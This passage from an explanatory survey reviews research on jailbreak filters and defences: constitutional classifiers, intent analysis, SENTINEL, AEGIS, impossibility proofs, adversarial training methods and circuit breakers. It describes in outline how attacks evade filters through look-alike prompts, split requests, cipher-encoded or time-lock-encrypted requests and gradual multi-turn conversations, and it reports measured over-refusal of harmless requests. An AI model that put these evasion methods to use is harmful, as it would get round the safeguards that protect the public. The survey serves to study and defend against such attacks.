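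The prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public service. A filter can always become harder to beat by refusing more, so the prototype's resistance to attack is weak evidence about any filter a company could use in practice.

Willison, a blogger, objected to the goal of the test, arguing that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still expose a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues argue for counting universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. In a simplified model, they assume that a non-expert has a 95 percent chance of completing each step with detailed answers and a 50 percent chance with half the detail. Their best attacker got detailed answers to 60 percent of the questions, and they assume half-detailed answers to the rest, which gives 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 50 = 77 percent per step. The chance of completing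 50 steps is then 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent, with an unprotected model and 0.77⁵⁰, or about 2 in a million, with the protected one.

The argument is sound for long processes, but the exact figures depend on the steps being independent and on nobody retrying a failed step. The researchers acknowledge that people can retry. Willison's objection still holds for a harm that needs only one answer.

Anthropic opened a public test with eight questions in February 2025. According to The Decoder, participants sent about 300,000 messages over an estimated 3,700 hours before one of them got through all eight levels. The filters did worse than in the first test, although participants could use different methods on different levels.

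Sharma and colleagues also built a more practical version, with smaller models as filters and a longer list of permitted content. It covered only chemical weapons, and they tested it with automated attacks rather than human attackers. Of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the filters' training, 86 percent succeeded against the model with only its own safety training, and fewer than 5 percent succeeded when the filters were added. The filters increased the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7 percent.

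The test also compares the fine-tuned filters with a larger Claude model that the researchers prompted to give verdicts, without fine-tuning it. One version was given 32 examples, and another reasoned step by step. All the prompted versions stopped fewer attacks than the fine-tuned filters, refused more ordinary conversations and cost more to run. The developer of the fine-tuned filters ran this comparison, but the result is consistent with Jin and colleagues' test, in which GPT-4o, a capable model with a written policy, misjudged what to block.

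An increase of 0.38 percentage points amounts to 380 more refusals in every 100,000 conversations. Nearly all of these were probably mistakes, since it is unlikely that hundreds of those users wanted chemical weapons. The false positive rate was higher, at about 1.74 percent, when the researchers applied the improved method to the broader policy from the first test, which also covered other weapons of mass destruction. Refusals also rose more for questions about chemistry than for conversations in general.

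Anthropic now lists real-time classifiers among the safeguards on its deployed models, and it gives some users access to models whose output the classifiers don't restrict. Such exemptions could spare working chemists many of the false alarms, if the company can verify who is a chemist. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a version of the filters that uses less compute because it runs the more demanding check only on exchanges that a quick first check flags.

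## Can a filter detect an intent that the prompt never states?

A meaning-based filter can catch a misspelling or a string of nonsense because the prompt still contains the forbidden request in some form. If the intent is only implied, the filter may not have the information to infer it, and what is missing depends on the kind of prompt:

| Case | Example | What the filter lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Figurative or indirect description | A user describes an otter in a yellow raincoat | How the finished picture will look |
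| Harmless text with a harmless picture | A user asks for a photograph of a real toy shop with a sign saying that inspectors have closed it | How a viewer will read the words and the picture together |
| Split request | A user gets an otter, a raincoat and a background in three separate conversations, then combines them | The other parts and the plan for combining them |

In the toy-shop example, the shop and the notice are each harmless, but together they make a false accusation against a business. A filter that checks text for abuse and pictures for nudity or gore would block neither. *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2024) reports that all nine image generators tested produced harmful combinations of text and picture, at rates of about 10 to 70 percent, and that common filters failed to stop them. To catch the toy-shop picture, a filter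 would have to read the notice in the finished image, connect it with the shop and establish that no inspector had closed it.

### Asking for the user's purpose first

One way to supply a missing purpose is to have the language model work it out before it answers. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, do this in two stages, without any extra training:

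1. The model receives the prompt with an instruction to state the user's essential intention, paying attention to safety, ethics and the law.
2. It then receives the exchange so far, with an instruction to keep that intention in mind and give an answer that follows safety policy.

The study tested eight language models against up to five kinds of jailbreak. The table shows the average attack success rate for four of the models and includes two simpler defences: a reminder to behave safely, and a check that asks the model whether the prompt is harmful.

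| Model | No defence | Safety reminder | Harm check | Purpose stated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 82.1% | 49.8% | 42.8% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 60.0% | 5.4% | 8.1% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.8% | 0.1% | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 0.2% |

Stating the purpose made a very large difference for Vicuna-13B. For the other three models, a simple reminder did nearly as well.

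Even when Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's statement of the user's purpose with a blank or random words, attacks from one set succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. They attribute this to the format of the exchange. If they are right, much of the benefit comes from interrupting the jailbreak and repeating the safety instruction rather than from understanding the user. A correct statement also doesn't guarantee a safe answer. MPT-30B identified the harmful purpose of nearly every attack in a set but still gave harmful answers to 19.3 percent of them.

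These results provide little evidence about whether a filter can detect intent that a prompt never states. Most of the test prompts contained a harmful question within a long role-play or invented scene, so the model had to find the question rather than infer it. A prompt that implied a harmful question without stating it would be a harder test.

The method also affects people who never attempt a jailbreak. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, Llama 3's score fell from 78.8 to 69.6 percent and DeepSeek's from 86.4 to 78.6 percent, although Vicuna-13B's rose slightly. Zhang and colleagues don't consider the overall loss significant, but eight or nine points is a lot to lose for a model like Llama 3, which a reminder protects almost as well. The average time per prompt for Vicuna-13B rose from 15 to 22 seconds. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and Zhang and colleagues say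 the method still needs testing on more advanced ones.

### A third verdict for ambiguous prompts

Rahman and Harris (2025), in *Summary the Savior*, use a separate filter that classifies a summary of the prompt:

1. A small language model, fine-tuned for the task, lists the harmful words and phrases in the prompt.
2. Another small model writes a summary that concentrates on those words. The summary also says whether the prompt seems harmful, and why.
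3. A conventional classifier sorts the summary into one of three classes: harmful, harmless or "ambiguous harmful".

The filter blocks harmful prompts and passes harmless ones. It also passes ambiguous ones, but adds an instruction for the protected model to be careful. Rahman and Harris give the example of a writer who wants a convincing story about a drug dealer who never gets caught. A model can write that story without teaching anyone to deal drugs, so a refusal would be unnecessary, but a careless answer might include real instructions.

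The classifier was right 78 percent of the time on the original prompts and 95 percent of the time on the summaries. The summaries already contain a verdict, which makes the classifier's task easier. The same large language model produced the test labels and the reference summaries used in training, so the 95 percent partly measures agreement with that model.

Rahman and Harris then tested the filter on JailbreakBench, a public collection with 100 prompts for each attack. Across four attacks on three protected models, the attack success rate was 0 percent in every combination except one. When the attack used a language model to rewrite requests to Vicuna-13B, the rate was 22 percent, compared with 69 percent without a defence. A rival defence, Erase-and-Check, reduced it to 0 percent in the same case. All the successful attacks were prompts that the filter had marked as ambiguous and that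 Vicuna answered despite the warning. The results may be too favourable, because Rahman and Harris list JailbreakBench among the sources of their training data.

Among the rewritten requests that the filter marked as ambiguous, the warning cut the attack success rate from 76 to 0 percent on GPT-4 but only from 100 to 29 percent on Vicuna. Blocking every ambiguous prompt would have cut both rates to zero. On 200 mostly harmless prompts, the warning left the refusal rate unchanged at 3 percent for Vicuna and 7 percent for Llama 2, while blocking raised it to 9 and 12 percent. A separate class for ambiguous prompts is therefore useful if the protected model can follow a warning. The refusal figures are rough because the filter marked only 16 of the 200 prompts as ambiguous.

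### Reading the answer and the conversation

A model's answer can show what a prompt was really asking for. If a user hides a request in a long story and the model complies, the answer will be about the request and not the rest of the story. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reactivating Alignment*, use this in a defence called SENTINEL, which checks the answer at intervals while the model is writing it. Each check has four steps:

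1. SENTINEL divides the prompt and the unfinished answer into short, overlapping passages, and represents the meaning of each by numbers from inside the model.
2. It looks for passages in the prompt and the answer that match in meaning, and gives them high weights.
3. It keeps the words with high weights and drops the others.
4. It measures how closely the model's internal response to these words resembles its response to openly harmful requests. If the resemblance is too strong, it stops the answer.

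In the second step, SENTINEL chooses weights p for the prompt's passages and q for the answer's passages to minimise

pᵀD₁₂q − α(pᵀD₁₁p + qᵀD₂₂q).

D₁₂ contains the distances in meaning between prompt passages and answer passages, so the first term is small when the heavily weighted passages match. D₁₁ and D₂₂ contain the distances within the prompt and within the answer. Subtracting these terms favours a varied selection and prevents all the weight from falling on one passage. The constant α sets the balance.

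On HarmBench, a jailbreak test with 300 cases per attack, SENTINEL kept the attack success rate below 5 percent for Mistral-7B, a model with weak safety training, and close to 3 percent for Llama 3 8B. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that about 97.5 percent of harmless prompts would pass. If 99,000 of 100,000 prompts are harmless, as in the earlier example, SENTINEL would still block about 2,500 harmless prompts.

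SENTINEL can separate a request from the story around it, but it can't recover a purpose that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When a user splits a request into parts, the filter needs to see the other parts. If they are in the same conversation, the operator can have the filter read all of it instead of only the latest message. If the user starts a new conversation for each part, the operator would have to keep records and link them by account. The user could get around this with a second account or another company's model. Long records also produce more false alarms, because a crime novelist may ask about poisons, police procedure and border crossings over a few months without planning a crime.

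### Look-alikes in image generators

When a prompt describes harmful content indirectly, the picture contains the information that the prompt leaves out. *AEGIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that use visual synonyms, the harmless look-alikes that also worked on early versions of DALL·E 3. It compares the internal states of Stable Diffusion v1.4 as the model generated images from look-alike prompts, openly harmful prompts and harmless ones. In the early steps, the states for look-alike prompts resembled those for harmless prompts, but partway through they moved towards those for openly harmful prompts.

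AEGIS therefore works inside the image generator as the picture forms, rather than filtering the prompt. The operator first chooses an anchor, a prompt that openly names the forbidden content, and then identifies the attention heads that best separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Attention heads are small units in the denoising network that combine information from the prompt and the developing picture. In one analysis, about 10 percent of the heads accounted for nearly 70 percent of the total importance.

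At each drawing step, AEGIS compares a selected head's output v with its output a for the anchor, and replaces v with

v′ = v − α · ω · ‖v‖ · â.

Here â is a scaled to length 1, ‖v‖ is the length of v, and α sets the strength of the correction. The factor ω is the similarity between v and a (the cosine of the angle between them) divided by a constant β, with the result limited to the range 0 to 1. If v doesn't resemble a at all, ω is 0 and there is no correction. The correction grows to full strength as the similarity rises to β.

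Huang and colleagues tested AEGIS on 89 look-alike prompts for nudity and 121 for bloody violence. The table shows the share of prompts that produced a picture an automatic detector flagged as unsafe. SafeGuider, described earlier, classifies the text encoder's output.

| Generator and defence | Nudity | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, no defence | 98% | 65% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, SafeGuider | 37% | 11% |
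| Stable Diffusion v1.4, AEGIS | 3% | 0% |
| FLUX.1, no defence | 85% | 58% |
| FLUX.1, AEGIS | 40% | 26% |

SafeGuider's rate was 7 percent on openly sexual prompts, so the look-alikes were much harder for it. We would expect this if the encoded text contains little of the harmful meaning. AEGIS did far better on the older generator, but many of the attacks still worked on FLUX.1, a newer generator with a different design.

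The nudity figures need some caution because the detector also counted bare feet, armpits and bellies as unsafe. AEGIS also had an advantage because Huang and colleagues used 60 look-alike prompts per category to find the right heads, while the rival methods used none. When they gave look-alike examples to an existing concept erasure method, its rate for nudity fell from 80 to 0 percent. However, they report that AEGIS was better at preserving harmless pictures that resemble unsafe ones, such as those of chopped tomatoes and mannequins. It also added less than a second to the 3.1 seconds needed to draw a picture.

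A company could try the same approach for Pondo, with the character's name in the anchor. It would need access to its generator's internals, and the generator would have to have learned what Pondo looks like. The approach wouldn't help with the toy shop, because that picture looks like any other picture of a shop with a sign, and the harm comes from the false claim.

### What the impossibility proofs establish

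Some researchers argue that no filter can be fully reliable, however good its training. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) begin with computer programs, which language models can read and write. By Rice's theorem (1953), no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter that has to block programs according to what they do will therefore misjudge some of them or never give an answer. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to machines with unlimited memory, which don't exist, but they point out that detecting malicious software is hard in practice too.

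Their next result concerns a filter that sees only the model's answer. It has three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation, such as a cipher, to its answer if the user asks.
- The user may know how to reverse the transformation, and the filter doesn't know which ones the user can reverse.
- A forbidden text is still forbidden after the transformation if the user can recover it.

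For any forbidden text and any permitted text, some reversible transformation turns the first into the second. Any answer that looks harmless could therefore be an encoded forbidden answer, so a filter that must stop every forbidden answer would have to block all answers.

The proof doesn't cover filters that also check the prompt. A request for a coded answer may be visible there, as it is to Anthropic's input filter. The proof also doesn't show how often real attacks succeed. A model may make mistakes with a complicated cipher, though Glukhov and colleagues expect fewer mistakes if the model has access to software tools.

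Their argument about split requests applies more widely, including to filters that read prompts and answers together. They describe a forbidden text w as a set of parts e₁ to eₙ combined according to a structure S, so that w = S(e₁, …, eₙ). If the user requests each part in a separate conversation, a filter can correctly judge every part harmless and still fail to stop the user from assembling w. Blocking the parts as well doesn't solve the problem in general, because any text can be broken down further, eventually into single letters.

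The argument assumes that the user knows S and which parts to request. Glukhov and colleagues note that this limits the danger, since someone who could assemble a forbidden text from single letters would already know the text. Splitting a request is most useful to a person who understands the overall plan but can't produce some of the parts. Because a filter can't guarantee safety here, Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

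*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers a filter that has much less computing time than the model it protects. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. In one such puzzle, the task is to compute r^(2^t) mod n, where n is the product of two large secret primes. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can use them as a shortcut. Anyone else is thought to need t squarings, one after another, so using more computers doesn't help.

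In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request so that reading it requires solving a puzzle. The encrypted request looks like a string of random numbers. Language models use random numbers to choose their words, so the attacker can use this string in their place to generate an ordinary-looking prompt. The protected model recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

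The theorem requires that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter is significantly faster than the model, and that the filter can't examine the model's internal workings. It also requires a model that decodes hidden requests in this way. Ball and colleagues admit that the model they construct may be contrived, but they point out that in 2016 thieves took over $60 million from a system built on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a weakness that had once seemed purely theoretical.

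The theorem implies that nobody can design a fast external filter guaranteed to work for every possible model. Some models may still have no such prompts, and filters may stop most attacks on the models people use. Anthropic's smaller filters, for instance, stopped most of the jailbreaks tried against them. The theorem doesn't cover defences that use the model's internal numbers, such as SENTINEL and AEGIS, though this doesn't prove that they are secure.

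Ball and colleagues have a further theorem about filters that check answers that holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The theorem assumes that an answer's harm depends on facts that neither the filter nor the model can look up. That may be realistic for a complex business plan with hidden consequences, but not for a picture of Pondo, which anyone who knows the character can recognise.

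### Ordinary users and the cost of guessing

Ordinary users are unlikely to build the encrypted requests in the proofs, which take cryptographic skill and, in Ball and colleagues' case, an unusual model. But they do write indirect descriptions, for example when they have forgotten a character's name. Deliberate look-alike prompts don't take much skill either, since Huang and colleagues had an open language model write theirs. Even if few users try, one success may be enough when the harm is severe.

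However, a filter that infers intent will sometimes flag prompts from people who meant no harm. A nurse who asks what dose of a medicine is fatal may type the same sentence as a poisoner, so better language understanding can't tell them apart. A history teacher may ask why a piece of racist propaganda persuaded people, and a painter may want a battlefield to look convincing. If the filter treats all such prompts as harmful, it will block legitimate uses in medicine, education and art.

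The right decision depends on how many of the people who send a given prompt mean harm. Suppose that this share is q, that blocking a harmful user prevents harm worth H, and that refusing a harmless user costs C. Blocking the prompt is worthwhile only if

qH > (1 − q)C.

If one sender in 1,000 means harm, blocking a prompt is justified only if the harm from answering that sender is more than 999 times the harm from refusing a harmless one. This may be true of a question about making a chemical weapon, but it probably isn't true of a request for a picture of an otter in a raincoat, where the possible harm is one unauthorised picture of a cartoon character.

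The calculation assumes that a refusal prevents the harm. If the fatal dose is in pharmacology textbooks, a refusal delays the poisoner by only a few minutes and H is close to zero, while the nurse still goes without an answer. The operator could ask users to explain their purpose, but a poisoner can claim to be a nurse. The explanation helps only if the operator can verify it, for example by checking a professional registration, which costs money and requires users to give up some privacy.

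## Does adversarial training prepare a model for attacks it has not seen?

After adversarial training, a model may refuse a prompt that has got past every filter. Developers generate attacks and train the model to refuse them, hoping it will also refuse attacks they did not generate. In published tests, models often refuse new attacks that resemble the training attacks but often fail to refuse those that differ from them.

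### A search inside the training loop

Researchers first used adversarial training on image classifiers, which can mistake a panda for a gibbon after changes to the pixels that no person would notice. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write the general objective as

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ T(x)} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here x is an input, y is the right output and f_θ is the model with weights θ. The loss L measures how wrong the model's output is, E is the average over the training examples, and T(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make to x. The inner step searches T(x) for the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed inputs. Because the two steps alternate, the attacks keep adapting to the model as it improves. Some concept-erasure and language-model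 unlearning methods use the same inner search.

A language model can give countless harmful answers to one request, so each training example contains a harmful request x, a refusal y and one harmful answer ŷ. The inner search looks for the δ that makes ŷ most likely, and the outer step minimises

−log f_θ(y | x + δ) + log f_θ(ŷ | x + δ) − log f_θ(y_u | x_u).

The first term makes the refusal more likely and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third trains the model to give a good answer y_u to an ordinary request x_u. Without it, the model can lower its loss by refusing everything.

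### Tokens, embeddings and hidden activations

The choice of T(x) determines which attacks the model trains on and how much computation the training takes. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes R2D2, a method that trains the model on harmful requests followed by odd strings of actual tokens found by an automated search. Finding one string took 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre processor, even for a model with only 7 billion parameters (weights). To save time, R2D2 kept a pool of 180 attacks and slightly improved eight of them at each of 500 training steps. Every 50 steps, it reset a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. Training still took 16 hours on eight A100s.

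The same kind of search then succeeded on 5.9 percent of requests to the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8 percent for Llama 2 7B, an openly available model with strong safety training. The improvement was smaller for attacks in which a language model rewrites the request. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that developers may have to train on several kinds of attack.

Xhonneux and colleagues moved the search to the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts its tokens. A search over tokens has to try one replacement after another, but a search over embeddings can move each one slightly in any direction. It can therefore follow the gradient, the direction that most quickly makes the harmful answer more likely, and needs only ten steps. They capped each movement at 5 to 10 percent of the average size of an embedding. They named the basic method CAT, for continuous adversarial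 training.

By their count of passes through the model, R2D2 needs at least 299 times as much computation as this approach. The gap in dollars is much smaller. *MixAT* (Dékány and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training Zephyr-7B, another open model, costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT. The two comparisons differ partly because the count of passes assumes 2,000 training steps for R2D2, while Mazeika and colleagues report 500.

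Latent adversarial training searches for attacks deeper in the model, in the numbers that each layer passes to the next, called hidden activations. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) changed the activations at four layers while the model processed the prompt. Hidden activations represent more abstract features than embeddings do, so the researchers expected training there to remove more of the internal processes that produce harmful answers.

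An experiment on Llama 3 8B compared latent training with plain refusal training, which uses harmful requests but no attacks. The latent version also included embedding attacks.

| Attack on Llama 3 8B | Original model | Refusal training | With latent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| String found by search | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |

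Plain refusal training accounts for most of the improvement against supplied openings and strings found by search, but the success rate of attacks using rewritten requests rose after it. Latent training lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.8 to 61.3 percent. In a parallel experiment on Llama 2, latent training needed about 1/36 as many processor hours as R2D2.

### Does protection in one space carry over to another?

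Embedding training covers a small region around the tokens of the original request. A prompt with an added string has extra tokens, and a paraphrase has different ones, so neither lies inside that region. The training objective therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will resist these attacks, and experiments are needed to show whether the training helps.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that training a model on embedding attacks also helps it resist attack strings found by search. Across versions of Gemma, a small Google model, the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under token attacks had a correlation of 0.99, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 suggests that only four models were compared. Their control test is better evidence, because fine-tuning Gemma without the embedding attacks did not make it more robust. The 2026 paper *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial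 Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* offers a theoretical explanation for why the protection carries over, and uses it to derive a modified training method.

Protection from adversarial training carries over less well to paraphrases. Dékány and colleagues attacked differently trained versions of Zephyr-7B with the same 40 harmful requests from HarmBench. The "any attack" column counts a request if at least one of seven kinds of prompt, including the plain request, succeeded. The last column shows the share of harmless requests answered on XSTest, a set of 250 questions designed to reveal over-refusal.

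| Training | Searched string | Persuasive paraphrase | Rewriting by a language model | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 85.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5.0% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Paraphrases only | 55.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

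R2D2, which is trained on attack strings found by search, stopped all such strings but let through 65 percent of the persuasive paraphrases. A model trained on paraphrases resisted them but was vulnerable to the search-generated strings. An attacker who can choose between the two methods would succeed against either model on most requests.

The version of Llama 3 that Sheshadri and colleagues trained with latent adversarial training and released also did worse in this wider test. No string found by automated search worked, but hand-written jailbreaks succeeded on 25 percent of requests, and at least one attack succeeded on 40 percent. When Dékány and colleagues trained their own version with the published code, at least one attack succeeded on 67.5 percent of requests.

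For rewriting attacks on the R2D2 model, Dékány and colleagues report a success rate of 7.5 percent and Xhonneux and colleagues report 40 percent. The two groups also disagree about whether R2D2 or CAT resists these attacks better, since Xhonneux and colleagues measured a success rate of 10 percent against CAT. Different settings may explain the conflict, because the success of a rewriting attack depends on which language model does the rewriting and on the number of tries.

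### Refusing to tell a story

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that R2D2 largely preserved the model's general performance. The trained model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of 10, against 6.5 for a comparable model. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". Most of the harmful requests in its training data were commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands. It also answered harmful requests when they were worded politely, so the same habit caused both over-refusal and missed attacks.

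In Dékány and colleagues' tests, the R2D2 model answered only 30 percent of 40 simple, harmless requests phrased as commands. Standard knowledge tests such as MMLU had not revealed the problem. Researchers usually run them without the chat template, the formatting that marks text as a user's message, so a model that refuses most requests in chat can still score well.

### Mixing the searches

MixAT, the method in the last row of the table, combines paraphrases with embedding attacks. A language model first rewrites the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. The inner search then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten request. In symbols, the set of permitted inputs is

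{x′ + δ : x′ ∈ R(x), ‖δ‖ ≤ ε},

where R(x) contains the paraphrases of x and ε limits the size of the perturbation. By default, about half of the training batches use paraphrases and half use the original requests.

Dékány and colleagues also trained Zephyr on the two attacks separately, in alternating batches, instead of combining them as MixAT does. At least one test attack then succeeded on 22.5 percent of requests, compared with 15 percent for MixAT. The training attacks also have to be updated as the model changes. When the researchers generated them all in advance against the original Llama 3, at least one test attack succeeded on 52.5 percent of requests, compared with 25 percent when they generated them during training.

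MixAT reduced the any-attack rate on all four models in the main test, but it also made them refuse many more harmless requests:

| Model | Any attack, before | Any attack, after | XSTest requests answered, before | XSTest requests answered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 15.0% | 98.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.0% | 25.0% | 98.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 15.0% | 99.2% | 40.4% |
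| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 7.5% | 98.8% | 47.2% |

Dékány and colleagues describe this as the best balance between robustness and usefulness among the methods they tested, but three of the models refused more than half of the harmless XSTest questions. These questions deliberately resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would be refused less often. The models answered between 85 and 97.5 percent of the 40 simpler requests, but a public service could hardly accept a model that refuses 15 percent of simple requests. The largest model kept almost all of its general knowledge, with its MMLU score falling from 81.1 to 80.7 percent, but its MT-Bench score fell from 85.4 to 70.3 out of 100.

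The attack figures are also imprecise because they come from only 40 harmful requests. A rate of 15 percent is six requests, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 29 percent.

Developers can adjust the balance between protection and ability after training. MixAT stores its changes in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can multiply by a constant before adding them to the model. On Zephyr, a constant between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the protection with little loss of ability, while anything above 1 made the model refuse many harmless requests.

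*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) introduces WARDEN, a method that changes how the outer step averages its losses. Earlier methods give every attack in a batch equal weight, so a few very successful attacks may have little influence. WARDEN gives an attack with loss L a weight proportional to exp(L/τ), and automatically adjusts τ during training. An attack with a loss of 3 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with a loss of 1 when τ is 1, but only about 1.2 times as much when τ is 10.

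WARDEN helped most where many attacks still succeeded after the earlier training. On Mistral-7B, it reduced the average attack success rate for one embedding-based method from 44.1 to 20.6 percent. On Llama 3, one version reduced the rate to zero, but the model answered only 65 percent of 40 simple harmless requests. Another version reduced it from 6.25 to 4.5 percent and kept the model about as useful as ordinary CAT did. The tests covered plain requests, hand-written jailbreaks and two automated attacks, but not persuasive paraphrases or PAIR (the rewriting attack in the Zephyr table), both of which had often succeeded against CAT.

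### Do larger models resist better?

A model's size alone offers little protection. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within six families of models ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Robustness differed greatly between families, which suggests that training data and methods matter more than size. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) also finds that size doesn't predict robustness among seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The ranking of those models depended on how the researchers measured success.

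Model size may matter more once developers add adversarial training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, but used more computation overall because each example took more to process. On a spam-detection task, attackers had the advantage at every model size. When the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling the computation used to search for attacks. The trend suggested that defenders might eventually gain the advantage with much larger models.

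The MixAT results fit this only loosely. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had the lowest any-attack rate, but Llama 3 did worse than the slightly smaller Zephyr. Size also didn't make up for training on a narrow range of attacks, since at least one attack still succeeded on 82.5 percent of requests to the Qwen model after CAT. Training that model with MixAT cost about $53, compared with $11 for Zephyr, so price is unlikely to stop a company from using it on models of this size.

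### Circuit breakers

Developers who use adversarial training have to anticipate the forms an attack may take. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) train on the harmful output instead. They reason that many different prompts lead to the same harmful answer, and that the model must pass through similar internal states to produce it. If training disrupts those states, developers don't need to know which prompt will cause them.

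The method uses a set of harmful texts and a set of ordinary conversations. For a harmful text, let h be the internal state of the original model and h′ the state of the model in training. The first loss is

max(0, cos(h, h′)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two states. It falls to zero when they are at right angles, at which point the new state no longer resembles the one that led to the harmful answer. The second loss is the distance between the old and new states on ordinary conversations, and keeping it small preserves normal behaviour. Training starts with most of the weight on the first loss and gradually shifts some of it to the second. If the trained model begins a harmful answer, its text tends to break down or turn into a refusal.

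Zou and colleagues compared this with R2D2 on models based on Mistral-7B:

| Attack | Refusal training only | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched string | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Translation into other languages | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Average of ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

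R2D2 was slightly better against the attack it had trained on, while circuit breakers were much better against most of the others. Circuit breakers also lowered the MT-Bench score only from 7.60 to 7.53, while R2D2 scored 6.00. Part of that gap may come from the rest of R2D2's training, since its developers built it separately from Mistral's base model. The comparison also provides little evidence about over-refusal, because Zou and colleagues included XSTest among the ordinary conversations used in training, so it isn't an independent test of their model.

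*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) showed that the original tests of circuit breakers had overestimated their resistance to attacks on the embeddings. These attacks require access to the model's weights.

Attacks spread over several messages are a more practical problem for a public service. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, tested one that approaches a forbidden subject gradually. They ran it 20 times for each of ten harmful goals against Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, and an automated judge scored 54.2 percent of the attempts as successful. In Zou and colleagues' tests, single-message attacks on the same model had succeeded 3.8 percent of the time on average.

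To find out why, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise harmful content from the model's internal states. It was 99.9 percent accurate on single exchanges. They then took the harmful final answers from five successful conversations and varied how much of the earlier conversation the model was given. As they included more messages, the classifier generally labelled a smaller share of the same answer as harmful. The earlier messages had moved the internal states towards those of an ordinary conversation, so the circuit breaker was not triggered. The results were almost the same whether the model had written the earlier answers itself or received the whole exchange as one long prompt.

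*D-Judge* (2026), a paper on another defence, reports a milder result for the same pair of models. Circuit breakers reduced the average success rate of five multi-message attacks from 45.6 to 17.0 percent. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their attacker up to ten messages and ten chances to go back and try again, which may partly explain their higher figure. In both studies, circuit breakers did much worse than they did against single-message attacks.

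### Training a filter the same way

Developers can also use adversarial training on a filter. The attacker's aim is then to change a harmful text so that the filter passes it while a reader still understands it. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, divide these changes into three levels and collect results from earlier studies:

- At the character level, look-alike letters and invisible characters reduced a hate-speech classifier's accuracy from 91.8 to 13.1 percent.
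- At the word level, one attack reduced a misinformation detector's accuracy from 77.8 to 22.7 percent.
- At the sentence level, texts written by a language model fooled a hate-speech detector 90.7 percent of the time. In another study, rephrasing fooled a misinformation detector only 15.7 percent of the time.

Most existing defences train for one level. If the Pondo company trained its classifier on misspellings of the otter's name, the classifier might learn to recognise "P0ndo" but would get no practice with descriptions of the raincoat. Chai and colleagues therefore build a detector that relies on something common to all three levels, namely that the altered text keeps its meaning:

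1. A language model writes several new versions of the incoming text with the same meaning.
2. Several classifiers score the original and every new version.
3. The detector combines the scores, giving more weight to those it expects to be reliable.

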